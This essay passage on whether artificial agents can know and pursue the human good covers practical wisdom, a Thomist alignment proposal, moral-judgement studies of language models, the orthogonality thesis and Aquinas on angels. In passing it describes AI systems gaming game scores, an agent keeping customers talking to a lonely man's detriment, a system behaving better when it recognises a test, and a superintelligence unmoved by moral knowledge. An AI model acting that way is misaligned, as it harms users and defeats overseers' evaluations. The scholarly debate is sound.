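Someone who doesn't believe in angels can still ask whether Aquinas's description of them makes sense. If it does, living a human life is not the only possible way to learn about the human good. Thompson might deny that it makes sense. He could say that an angel knows what human beings need as we know what bobcats need, and that this differs from recognising a promise as binding on oneself. But the daughter asked whether friendship is good for her father, not for whoever answers her.

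### Knowing what is good and knowing what to do

Even if the agent knows that friendship is good for human beings, it may not know what the daughter should do. Her father may have asked her to leave him alone. She has to weigh his wishes against his health, and perhaps against a promise to her own children. Aristotle called the ability to judge such cases well *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

Groff and Symons argue that no artificial agent can have practical wisdom. They allow, for the sake of argument, that engineers could train a system on a large collection of good decisions until it usually acted well. It would then have the morality of a nice teenager, who wants to do the right thing and manages it in ordinary situations. But a practically wise adult also knows when to break a rule. Aristotle thought that situations vary too much for any set of rules to settle what to do in every case.

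One of their examples is a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day. His favourite band, which he has wanted to hear all his life, is playing in another city, and he will miss a day's watering if he goes. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, whereas many adults would forgive him for going. They also mention Gauguin, who left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. Some people excuse him because of the paintings, but few would excuse a bad painter who did the same.

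Groff and Symons ask how a machine could learn to rank considerations such as respect for persons and fairness. Engineers might train it on examples of each, but it would also need a way to rank them when a hospital is short of beds. A third set of examples might teach it to do that, but Groff and Symons ask whether this third ability would in turn need ranking against others. They discuss DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that was trained to follow 19 rules but couldn't resolve conflicts between them.

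Groff and Symons are probably right that nobody can write down rules for practical wisdom. But a language model doesn't need written rules. It can learn from cases in which people weighed respect against fairness and reached a decision, without separate training on each principle. People seem to acquire practical wisdom in much the same way, by seeing and making many particular decisions. Groff and Symons reply that wisdom isn't a matter of generalising from examples at all, but they don't explain how human beings come to have it, beyond saying that they cultivate it over time. If a third set of examples leads to a regress for machines, we would also like to know why the wise person's experience doesn't.

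They also acknowledge that their argument gives Kantians and utilitarians little reason to worry, because neither thinks that morality depends on practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense. The argument also doesn't show that an artificial agent couldn't know what is good for human beings in general. Nice teenagers know that friendship is good and that illness is bad, but they lack judgement about what to do when they can't have everything.

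### A Thomist proposal for AI

*Alignment to What?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on natural law to say what AI systems should aim at, while some other Thomists think the tradition's main lesson for AI is that machines don't understand. Researchers on AI alignment try to make AI systems act in ways that people intend or would approve of. The essayist thinks they have made great technical progress without agreeing on what the systems should be aligned to.

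The usual proposal is that an artificial agent could learn what is good for people from their preferences. The essayist objects that preferences are unstable, that satisfying them can harm the people who have them, and that we can't improve them unless we already have a standard of improvement. Rules written by a company or a committee have the same defect, because their authority comes from whoever chose them. If somebody else gains control of the system and changes the rules, there is no independent standard by which to judge the new rules worse.

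The essayist proposes a standard based on what things are. When a father teaching his daughter to draw tells her that a triangle ought to have three straight sides, he isn't expressing a preference. Likewise, a heart that doesn't circulate blood is defective, whatever anyone wants. On this view, to find out what is good for human beings, we should consult biology, psychology and the other sciences that study them, not people's preferences.

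The triangle is a poor example. If the girl draws four sides, the figure is a bad triangle but may be a good square. She ought to draw three sides only because she is trying to draw a triangle, so the standard depends partly on her aim. The heart is a better example because nobody has to intend it to pump. But biological functions don't always serve an animal's welfare, as the case of the elephant seals showed. The essayist also leaves the step from hearts to moral obligations for a second part.

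Two well-known proposals come close to this view, according to *Alignment to What?* In one, the philosopher Iason Gabriel considered aligning AI with people's objective well-being, including health, education and social relationships. He objected that people aren't always entitled to do what is in their interest. Stealing might benefit the thief, and punishing an innocent person might benefit a whole society. *Alignment to What?* replies that Gabriel was thinking of well-being as something to maximise for some people at the expense of others. It argues that a thief acts against well-being by stealing, because he harms his victim.

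This doesn't fully answer Gabriel. The thief acts against his victim's good, but that gives him a reason to stop only if he ought to care about other people's good as well as his own. As we have seen, this is hard to derive from a description of human nature. In the case of the innocent person, the essayist says that treating someone as a mere means is ruled out before any weighing begins. This claim, which the essayist promises to defend later, sounds more like Kant's ethics than a finding of biology.

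Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggested that an AI should do what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people we would like to be. The essayist objects that this is circular, because we must already know which knowledge is worth having and what makes a person better.

The objection is only partly right. Suppose a woman wants to eat a mushroom because she thinks it is safe. She wouldn't want it if she knew it was poisonous, and we can say this without a theory of what knowledge is worth having. Being more like the people we wish we were also depends on wishes we already have, so it needn't assume an objective standard. But this means Yudkowsky's proposal does rest on what people want. If someone wishes he were more ruthless, the proposal gives us no independent reason to say he is wrong.

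One commenter on the essay asked why the standard has to be objective and whether any knowledge is. The essayist answered that physicists can be wrong about physics because there is something for them to be wrong about, and that the same holds for human flourishing. Another commenter pointed out that the parts of living things rarely have just one function. Bones support the body, make blood cells and store calcium, and people eat together for friendship as well as food. The commenter added that human society would be poorer if everyone's mind worked the same way. The essayist agreed that functions overlap and that human nature allows for variety, but replied that there are still facts about what is good for an organism.

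That reply is reasonable, but the standard is harder to apply because people can live well in different ways. The old man may have been solitary all his life. To advise his daughter, an agent would have to know whether his solitude is one of those ways or a failure to live well, and it couldn't learn that from a list of the functions of human organs.

The essayist also claims that an objective standard could make AI safe in a way that preferences can't. But a standard can be objective without protecting anyone. Arithmetic doesn't depend on what we want, yet a dishonest shopkeeper can program a till to add up wrongly. Similarly, an objective human good would let us say that someone who had changed an AI system's aims had made it worse, but it wouldn't prevent him from changing them.

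Other Thomists could also object to the proposal. The essayist wants AI to "apprehend" what is good for human beings and not merely to follow a list of values, but if Feser is right, no AI can apprehend anything. A Thomist who agrees with Feser could still accept part of the proposal by treating the AI like a medical textbook. The book doesn't know that scurvy is bad for sailors, but its authors did, and it is a better book if it is right about human health than if it is written to please its readers.

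### What tests of moral judgement can show

Experiments can help us find out whether an AI system responds to the considerations that matter. Tabaczek mentions one study in which researchers had chatbots play games that economists use to measure trust and generosity, and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people. The chatbots mostly behaved within the human range, and when they differed from the typical person, they tended to be more cooperative. The study shows what the chatbots chose but not what their choices depended on, just as a child's correct answer to a sum doesn't show whether the child can add or has memorised the answer.

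In "Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making" (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder changed one thing at a time to find out what a model's answers depend on. They first gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the benefits of an action conflicted with a moral rule, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than the people did.

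In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" changed places. Most of the models tended to answer "no" either way, but people did not. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when a woman asks whether to report a colleague and when she asks whether to keep quiet. Those answers would not be based on the reasons for and against reporting him. A third study found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from the website Reddit. The researchers traced them to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

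Companies have since replaced the models in this experiment, so we can't assume that newer ones make the same mistake, but the method is still useful. The forester knows that an oak is sick partly because she would have judged differently if its crown had been full. Similarly, if an agent's advice about the old man changes when we add that he has taken up chess with a neighbour, but not when we reword the question, that is some evidence that the advice depends on what is good for him.

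Whether tests of this sort can show that an agent knows something depends on what knowledge is. Some philosophers think a person knows something if her belief is true and she formed it in a reliable way. On their view, passing enough of these tests could show that an artificial agent knows what is good for human beings, provided that it has beliefs at all. Feser would say the tests can't show this, because a perfect imitation would pass them too.

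Tests also need a standard for the right answers, and that standard usually comes from what people already believe. If a language model were trained entirely on the writings of Athenian citizens in Aristotle's time, its answer might be that some people are slaves by nature, however we worded the question. Aristotle would mark that answer correct, because he believed it too.

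## What would be good for an artificial agent, and whether knowing the good would move it

Suppose the artificial agent advises the daughter well, and her father starts seeing his friends again. That is good for him and probably for her, but it is less clear that it is good for the agent. If what is good for a thing depends on its nature, we first need to know an artificial agent's nature.

### Tools and living things

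Aristotle held that living things grow and heal from a source within them, and that artefacts don't. An Aristotelian could defend this contrast against the example of software that repairs itself by pointing to a similar case in the *Physics*. A doctor who cures her own fever has the source of her recovery within her, but only because this patient happens to be a doctor. Being able to cure fevers is not part of being a patient. On this defence, self-repair is likewise not part of being a computer, and engineers added it to some computers for their own purposes.

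In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagined tools that could work by themselves, on command or by anticipating what to do. If shuttles could weave unaided, he wrote, master craftsmen would need no assistants. He still called them tools, and he didn't suggest that weaving would be good for a shuttle.

Aquinas thought that an artefact's form is only an arrangement of materials that have natures of their own. The steel in a knife rusts and conducts heat because of what steel is, but it has no tendency to slice bread. We can apply this view to artificial agents as follows:

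1. An artefact's end comes from the people who make and use it.
2. An artefact is good of its kind when it serves that end well.
3. An artificial agent is an artefact.
4. So an artificial agent is good of its kind when it serves its makers' and users' ends well.

A good AI would then be good in the way a good knife is, and human goods would be its goods only because people assigned them to it. If engineers build the agent to help lonely people, the father's recovery counts as a success for it. If a company builds it to keep customers talking, an agent that persuades the father to stay at home and chat all day is good of its kind, even though that is very bad for him. Makers and users can also want different things. The company may want subscriptions while the daughter wants honest advice, so we can't judge whether the agent is good until we say whose purpose counts.

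The argument's claim about where an artefact's end comes from is less secure for trained systems than for knives. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) describes how some systems trained to play video games found ways to collect points without really playing, such as moving in circles indefinitely, though nobody had assigned them that goal.

An Aristotelian could call the circling a defect, because the designers wanted the system to play the game. But she would have to explain why becoming an oak is the acorn's own end if circling, which the system also persistently tends to do, isn't the system's. Her best answer is that growing completes the acorn, while collecting points doesn't complete the system. The accounts of function that Moosavi favours would support her, because points don't keep the program running the way a heart keeps an animal alive. An agent that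 earned money to pay for its own servers and repairs would be more like the animal, and it would be harder to deny that some things were good for it.

### Virtues for a different kind of mind

Dorobantu (2024) points out in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* that we can judge an AI by human purposes or on its own terms. He thinks we could judge it on its own terms only if it were conscious and able to choose. He assumes for the sake of argument that such an AI is possible, and argues that its virtues would be very unlike ours because its body, needs and experience of time would be different. It might not feel hunger when its battery ran low or have any urge to reproduce. If it thought thousands of times faster than we do, people might seem extremely slow to it.

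Some of the virtues Dorobantu imagines for an AI outwardly resemble human ones. The AI might be almost infinitely patient, but human patience means resisting the urge to hurry, and an AI without that urge would have nothing to resist. It might also understand the feelings of thousands of people at once without ever having been hurt itself. Other virtues would be stranger, such as a kind of temperance that limited how much it learned about its own workings.

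Dorobantu gets some support from Foot's view that human beings need promises because they depend on people they can't control. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that artificial agents might be able to make keeping an agreement one of their goals and let others verify that they had done so. Agents that could inspect one another like this would need trust much less, so trustworthiness might not be a virtue in them, at least towards one another.

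Dorobantu admits that his examples are speculative, and some of them fit language models poorly. These models don't have a complete view of their own workings, and they have learned so much from human writing that they may be less alien than he expects. He also infers virtues from abilities, but abilities alone don't show which traits are virtues. He worries that an AI's boundless curiosity could turn into a strange obsession, but we can't tell the virtue from the obsession unless we know what would complete such an agent. We can learn what wolves need by watching them, but artificial agents have no established way of life to watch. So we have reason to doubt that an artificial agent's good would be the same as ours, but we can't yet say what it would be.

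### A conception of the good without feelings

An artificial agent might not need consciousness to have a view about its own good. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good counts as a full member of society. A conception of the good is a view of what is worth pursuing for its own sake and what it would mean for one's life to go well. They argue that a system without feelings could have one if it could form, revise and reliably act on a stable description of its values and attachments. They don't think current systems can do this in the required way, or that future systems will unless someone designs them to.

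A critic might say that showing a profit rather than a loss isn't good for a spreadsheet, and that a complicated program is no different. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this objection assumes only feelings can make a life go better or worse. Some artists care about their work and not at all about their own happiness. An AI could likewise aim to learn as much as possible or to help the needy, and succeed or fail at it.

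The critic might then say that success would leave the AI unmoved, and so could not be good for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that philosophers worry about calling something good for people it leaves unmoved mainly because they think people are the best authorities on their own good. It would be odd to use that worry to overrule an AI's account of what it values.

A Thomist would object that a conception of the good can be wrong. She thinks the embezzler, for example, is mistaken about what is good for him. Suppose an artificial agent describes its good as learning all it can about beetles, and its engineers then replace "beetles" with "moths" in that description. It is hard to say whether the agent has lost anything. If someone talked the girl out of wondering about the moon, a Thomist could say that the girl had lost something even if she didn't miss it, because knowledge completes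 human beings. The Thomist can't say this about the agent without knowing what completes it.

Rawls wanted an account of persons that people could share whatever they believed about souls and natures. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are therefore asking what we would owe an artificial person, not what would complete it. We might owe it a hearing even if Thomists are right that it has no nature to complete.

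### The orthogonality thesis

An artificial agent may learn what is good for human beings, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it might not act on that knowledge. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. So an agent far more intelligent than any human being might want only to make as many paperclips as possible.

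Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal in its memory, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that the other combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that engineers could easily give a system whatever goal they chose. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis by arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could physically exist.

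Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He thinks the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack some ability needed to understand those facts.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) is less sure, and argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* that moral realism may undermine the thesis. The essay uses an example of Parfit's about a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pains that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. If he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week doesn't matter. Similarly, a vastly intelligent agent would see that happiness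 is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. We can set out the argument like this:

1. There are objective truths about what is worth pursuing.
2. A superintelligent agent would come to know these truths.
3. An agent that knew them would be moved to pursue what is worth pursuing.
4. So a superintelligent agent would pursue what is worth pursuing.

Moral realism is only the first premise of the argument, which also requires that the agent would know moral truths and that this knowledge would move it. Bentham's Bulldog argues that an agent able to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, and that if it could discover mathematical truths by reasoning, it could discover moral truths too. To support the claim that this knowledge would move the agent, the essay appeals to the man who ignores Tuesdays. But Bostrom uses the same man to show that someone can be irrational in this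 way and still plan brilliantly. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the objections have some force, and gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true.

### Dung's reply

Dung grants that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone and write excellent papers on ethics. The orthogonality thesis implies only that it might not care about the answers. In a summary of his argument, Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other team, which would make his old team less likely to win. So while he wants it to win, he has a reason to keep that goal. An agent that wants only paperclips has the same sort of reason to keep wanting them.

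This explains why an agent that judges everything by its present goal would keep that goal. But it doesn't show that every agent does so, and Bentham's Bulldog denies that a rational one would. The footballer might find out that his team cheats and stop wanting it to win. Dung replies that people don't revise their most basic drives, such as those for food and air, and that AI systems may differ from people. He points out that engineers can train a system to maximise almost any score very well, however pointless. He leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real problems in this way.

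Realists can also appeal to moral internalism. In its strong form, this is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that she morally ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If internalism is true, a superintelligence that knows what it ought to do must have some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

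Dung argues that internalism wouldn't protect us even if it were true, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give her students excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it, but they deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to follow it. An AI could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that the AI hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

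Dung is right about this, and his reply makes it harder for realists to defend both their extra premises at once. If knowing what one ought to do means being able to give the right answers, a superintelligence may well know it, but we have no guarantee that it will care. If such knowledge includes caring, intelligence may not be enough to acquire it.

It would also be hard to find out whether an agent cared. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest testing whether it still acts justly when injustice would serve its interests, and looking inside it to see what causes its choices. They admit that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

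### How Aquinas's angels went wrong

Thomists may seem to have a simpler route to the realist's conclusion, because they think the will follows the intellect, meaning that people want things because they understand them as good. In *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, Gonçalo Costa, who writes as The Respectable Thomist, says that films about murderous machines depend on a modern error. In these films, the machine's intellect only works out how to get what it already wants. Costa thinks a truly intelligent machine is impossible, but he argues that if one existed, it would see even more clearly than we do that exterminating humanity is evil, and so would never do it.

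Aquinas agrees with part of this. In New Advent's *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, he says that every being with an intellect is naturally inclined towards good in general, so no angel or demon could be evil by nature. A fox is naturally inclined only towards particular goods, such as food, and its slyness in getting them isn't evil in a fox. On this view, a being with an intellect could not have paperclips as its most basic goal and could want them only because they seemed good to it, so to this extent Aquinas would reject the orthogonality thesis.

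Aquinas believed that angels are much more intelligent than we are and that some of them had done evil. According to an editor's note at CCEL, he was arguing against Platonists who blamed all wrongdoing on the body and so thought that a pure spirit could not sin. His answer bears on artificial agents, since people sometimes expect a machine to behave well because it has no lust or anger.

Aquinas describes two ways to sin. An adulterer may know that adultery is wrong, but passion or habit leads him to mistake this particular act for a good one. Angels have no passions and had no bad habits before they first sinned, so their first sin can't have been this kind of mistake. A person can also sin by choosing something good in the wrong way, for example by praying without regard for the order that the Church has established. This doesn't require ignorance, only a failure to consider what one ought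 to consider. Aquinas thinks the devil sinned in this second way, by seeking happiness, which is good, through his own power and not as a gift from God.

In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says that every will naturally wants its owner's complete well-being. In his view, a creature ought to subordinate its own well-being to God, a higher end, but its nature doesn't guarantee that it will, so it has to choose to do so.

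Earlier in his career, Aquinas kept closer to the idea that evil depends on error. In *On Fallen Angels*, a selection from his first major work introduced by Robert Pasnau, he writes that "there can be error in the choices of angels", because something may look worth choosing until one considers all the circumstances. Some later Thomists took the opposite view. *The Angelic Will*, a chapter from a Thomist manual, describes the devil as refusing obedience with the fullest knowledge. If we told him that he had failed to foresee something, he would answer that he had foreseen it.

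If an angel's will follows its intellect, it is hard to see how the angel could fail to consider something. If its intellect had presented everything that mattered, its will should have followed, and otherwise the angel seems to have an excuse. *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery* explains that Aquinas has to place the defect in the will, because a defect in the intellect would excuse the sin or make it less serious. He can't say much more about why one angel considered the rule and another didn't. Still, people do something similar, as when a driver eager to get home knows the speed limit but doesn't look at her speedometer.

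The lesson Feser draws from the angels is nearly the opposite of Costa's. In *Intellectuals in hell* (2021), he agrees that anything with an intellect has a will, but argues that when the will is misdirected, a powerful intellect tends to look for excuses, and that clever people are better at inventing them.

Costa could reply that wanting happiness on one's own terms is very different from exterminating humanity, which is evil in itself. Someone who chose extermination would have to be mistaken, as the adulterer is. But Aquinas thought that the devil's pride led to envy, which made the devil grieve over what was good for human beings. If that is possible, a mind can understand our good better than we do and still oppose it.

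Thomists who think that no machine has an intellect have even less reason to be confident that the good would move an artificial agent. If they are right, a machine would have no natural inclination towards good in general. It would have whatever goals its makers had given it, on purpose or by accident, as Bostrom thinks.

### Knowing a good without sharing in it

Bentham's Bulldog assumes that happiness is worth pursuing for anyone who understands it. Someone who holds that goodness depends on a thing's nature can't take this for granted, because an agent can know what is good for another kind of thing without that being part of its own good. A pest controller, for example, may know that rats need water, company and somewhere dark to nest, and use this knowledge to get rid of them.

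An artificial agent could stand in the same relation to us:

1. Friendship is good for human beings because of their nature.
2. An artificial agent doesn't have a human nature.
3. So friendship may not be good for the agent.
4. Knowing that something is good for another kind of thing doesn't by itself move an agent to pursue it.
5. So an artificial agent could know that friendship is good for human beings and not be moved to protect it.

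This reason for doubt differs from Bostrom's and would remain even if the orthogonality thesis were false. Even if every intelligent agent pursued whatever it knew to be good for itself, it would not follow that it pursued what was good for us. Internalism doesn't help either, because it concerns judgements about what one ought to do, and "Friendship is good for human beings" isn't a judgement of that kind. The agent could sincerely believe it without being moved to act on it, as the pest controller believes that rats need company without being moved to provide it.

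Platonists and non-naturalists don't have this extra problem. If the old man's loneliness is bad absolutely, or gives everyone a reason to help him, an agent that knows this knows something relevant to its own choices, though it might still not care. Thomists could appeal to reason or to God, as they can with rational aliens, but they would be relying on something other than human nature. Aquinas also holds that even an angel that knows its final good has to choose to put that good first.

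An agent doesn't have to share in a good to care about it. Some shepherds raise guard dogs among sheep as puppies, and the dogs grow up to defend the flock, even though what is good for sheep, such as eating grass, isn't what is good for dogs. Engineers might similarly be able to train an artificial agent to care about what is good for human beings. But a guard dog doesn't learn to protect sheep by finding out more about what they need, since a wolf may know just as much about sheep and still hunt them.
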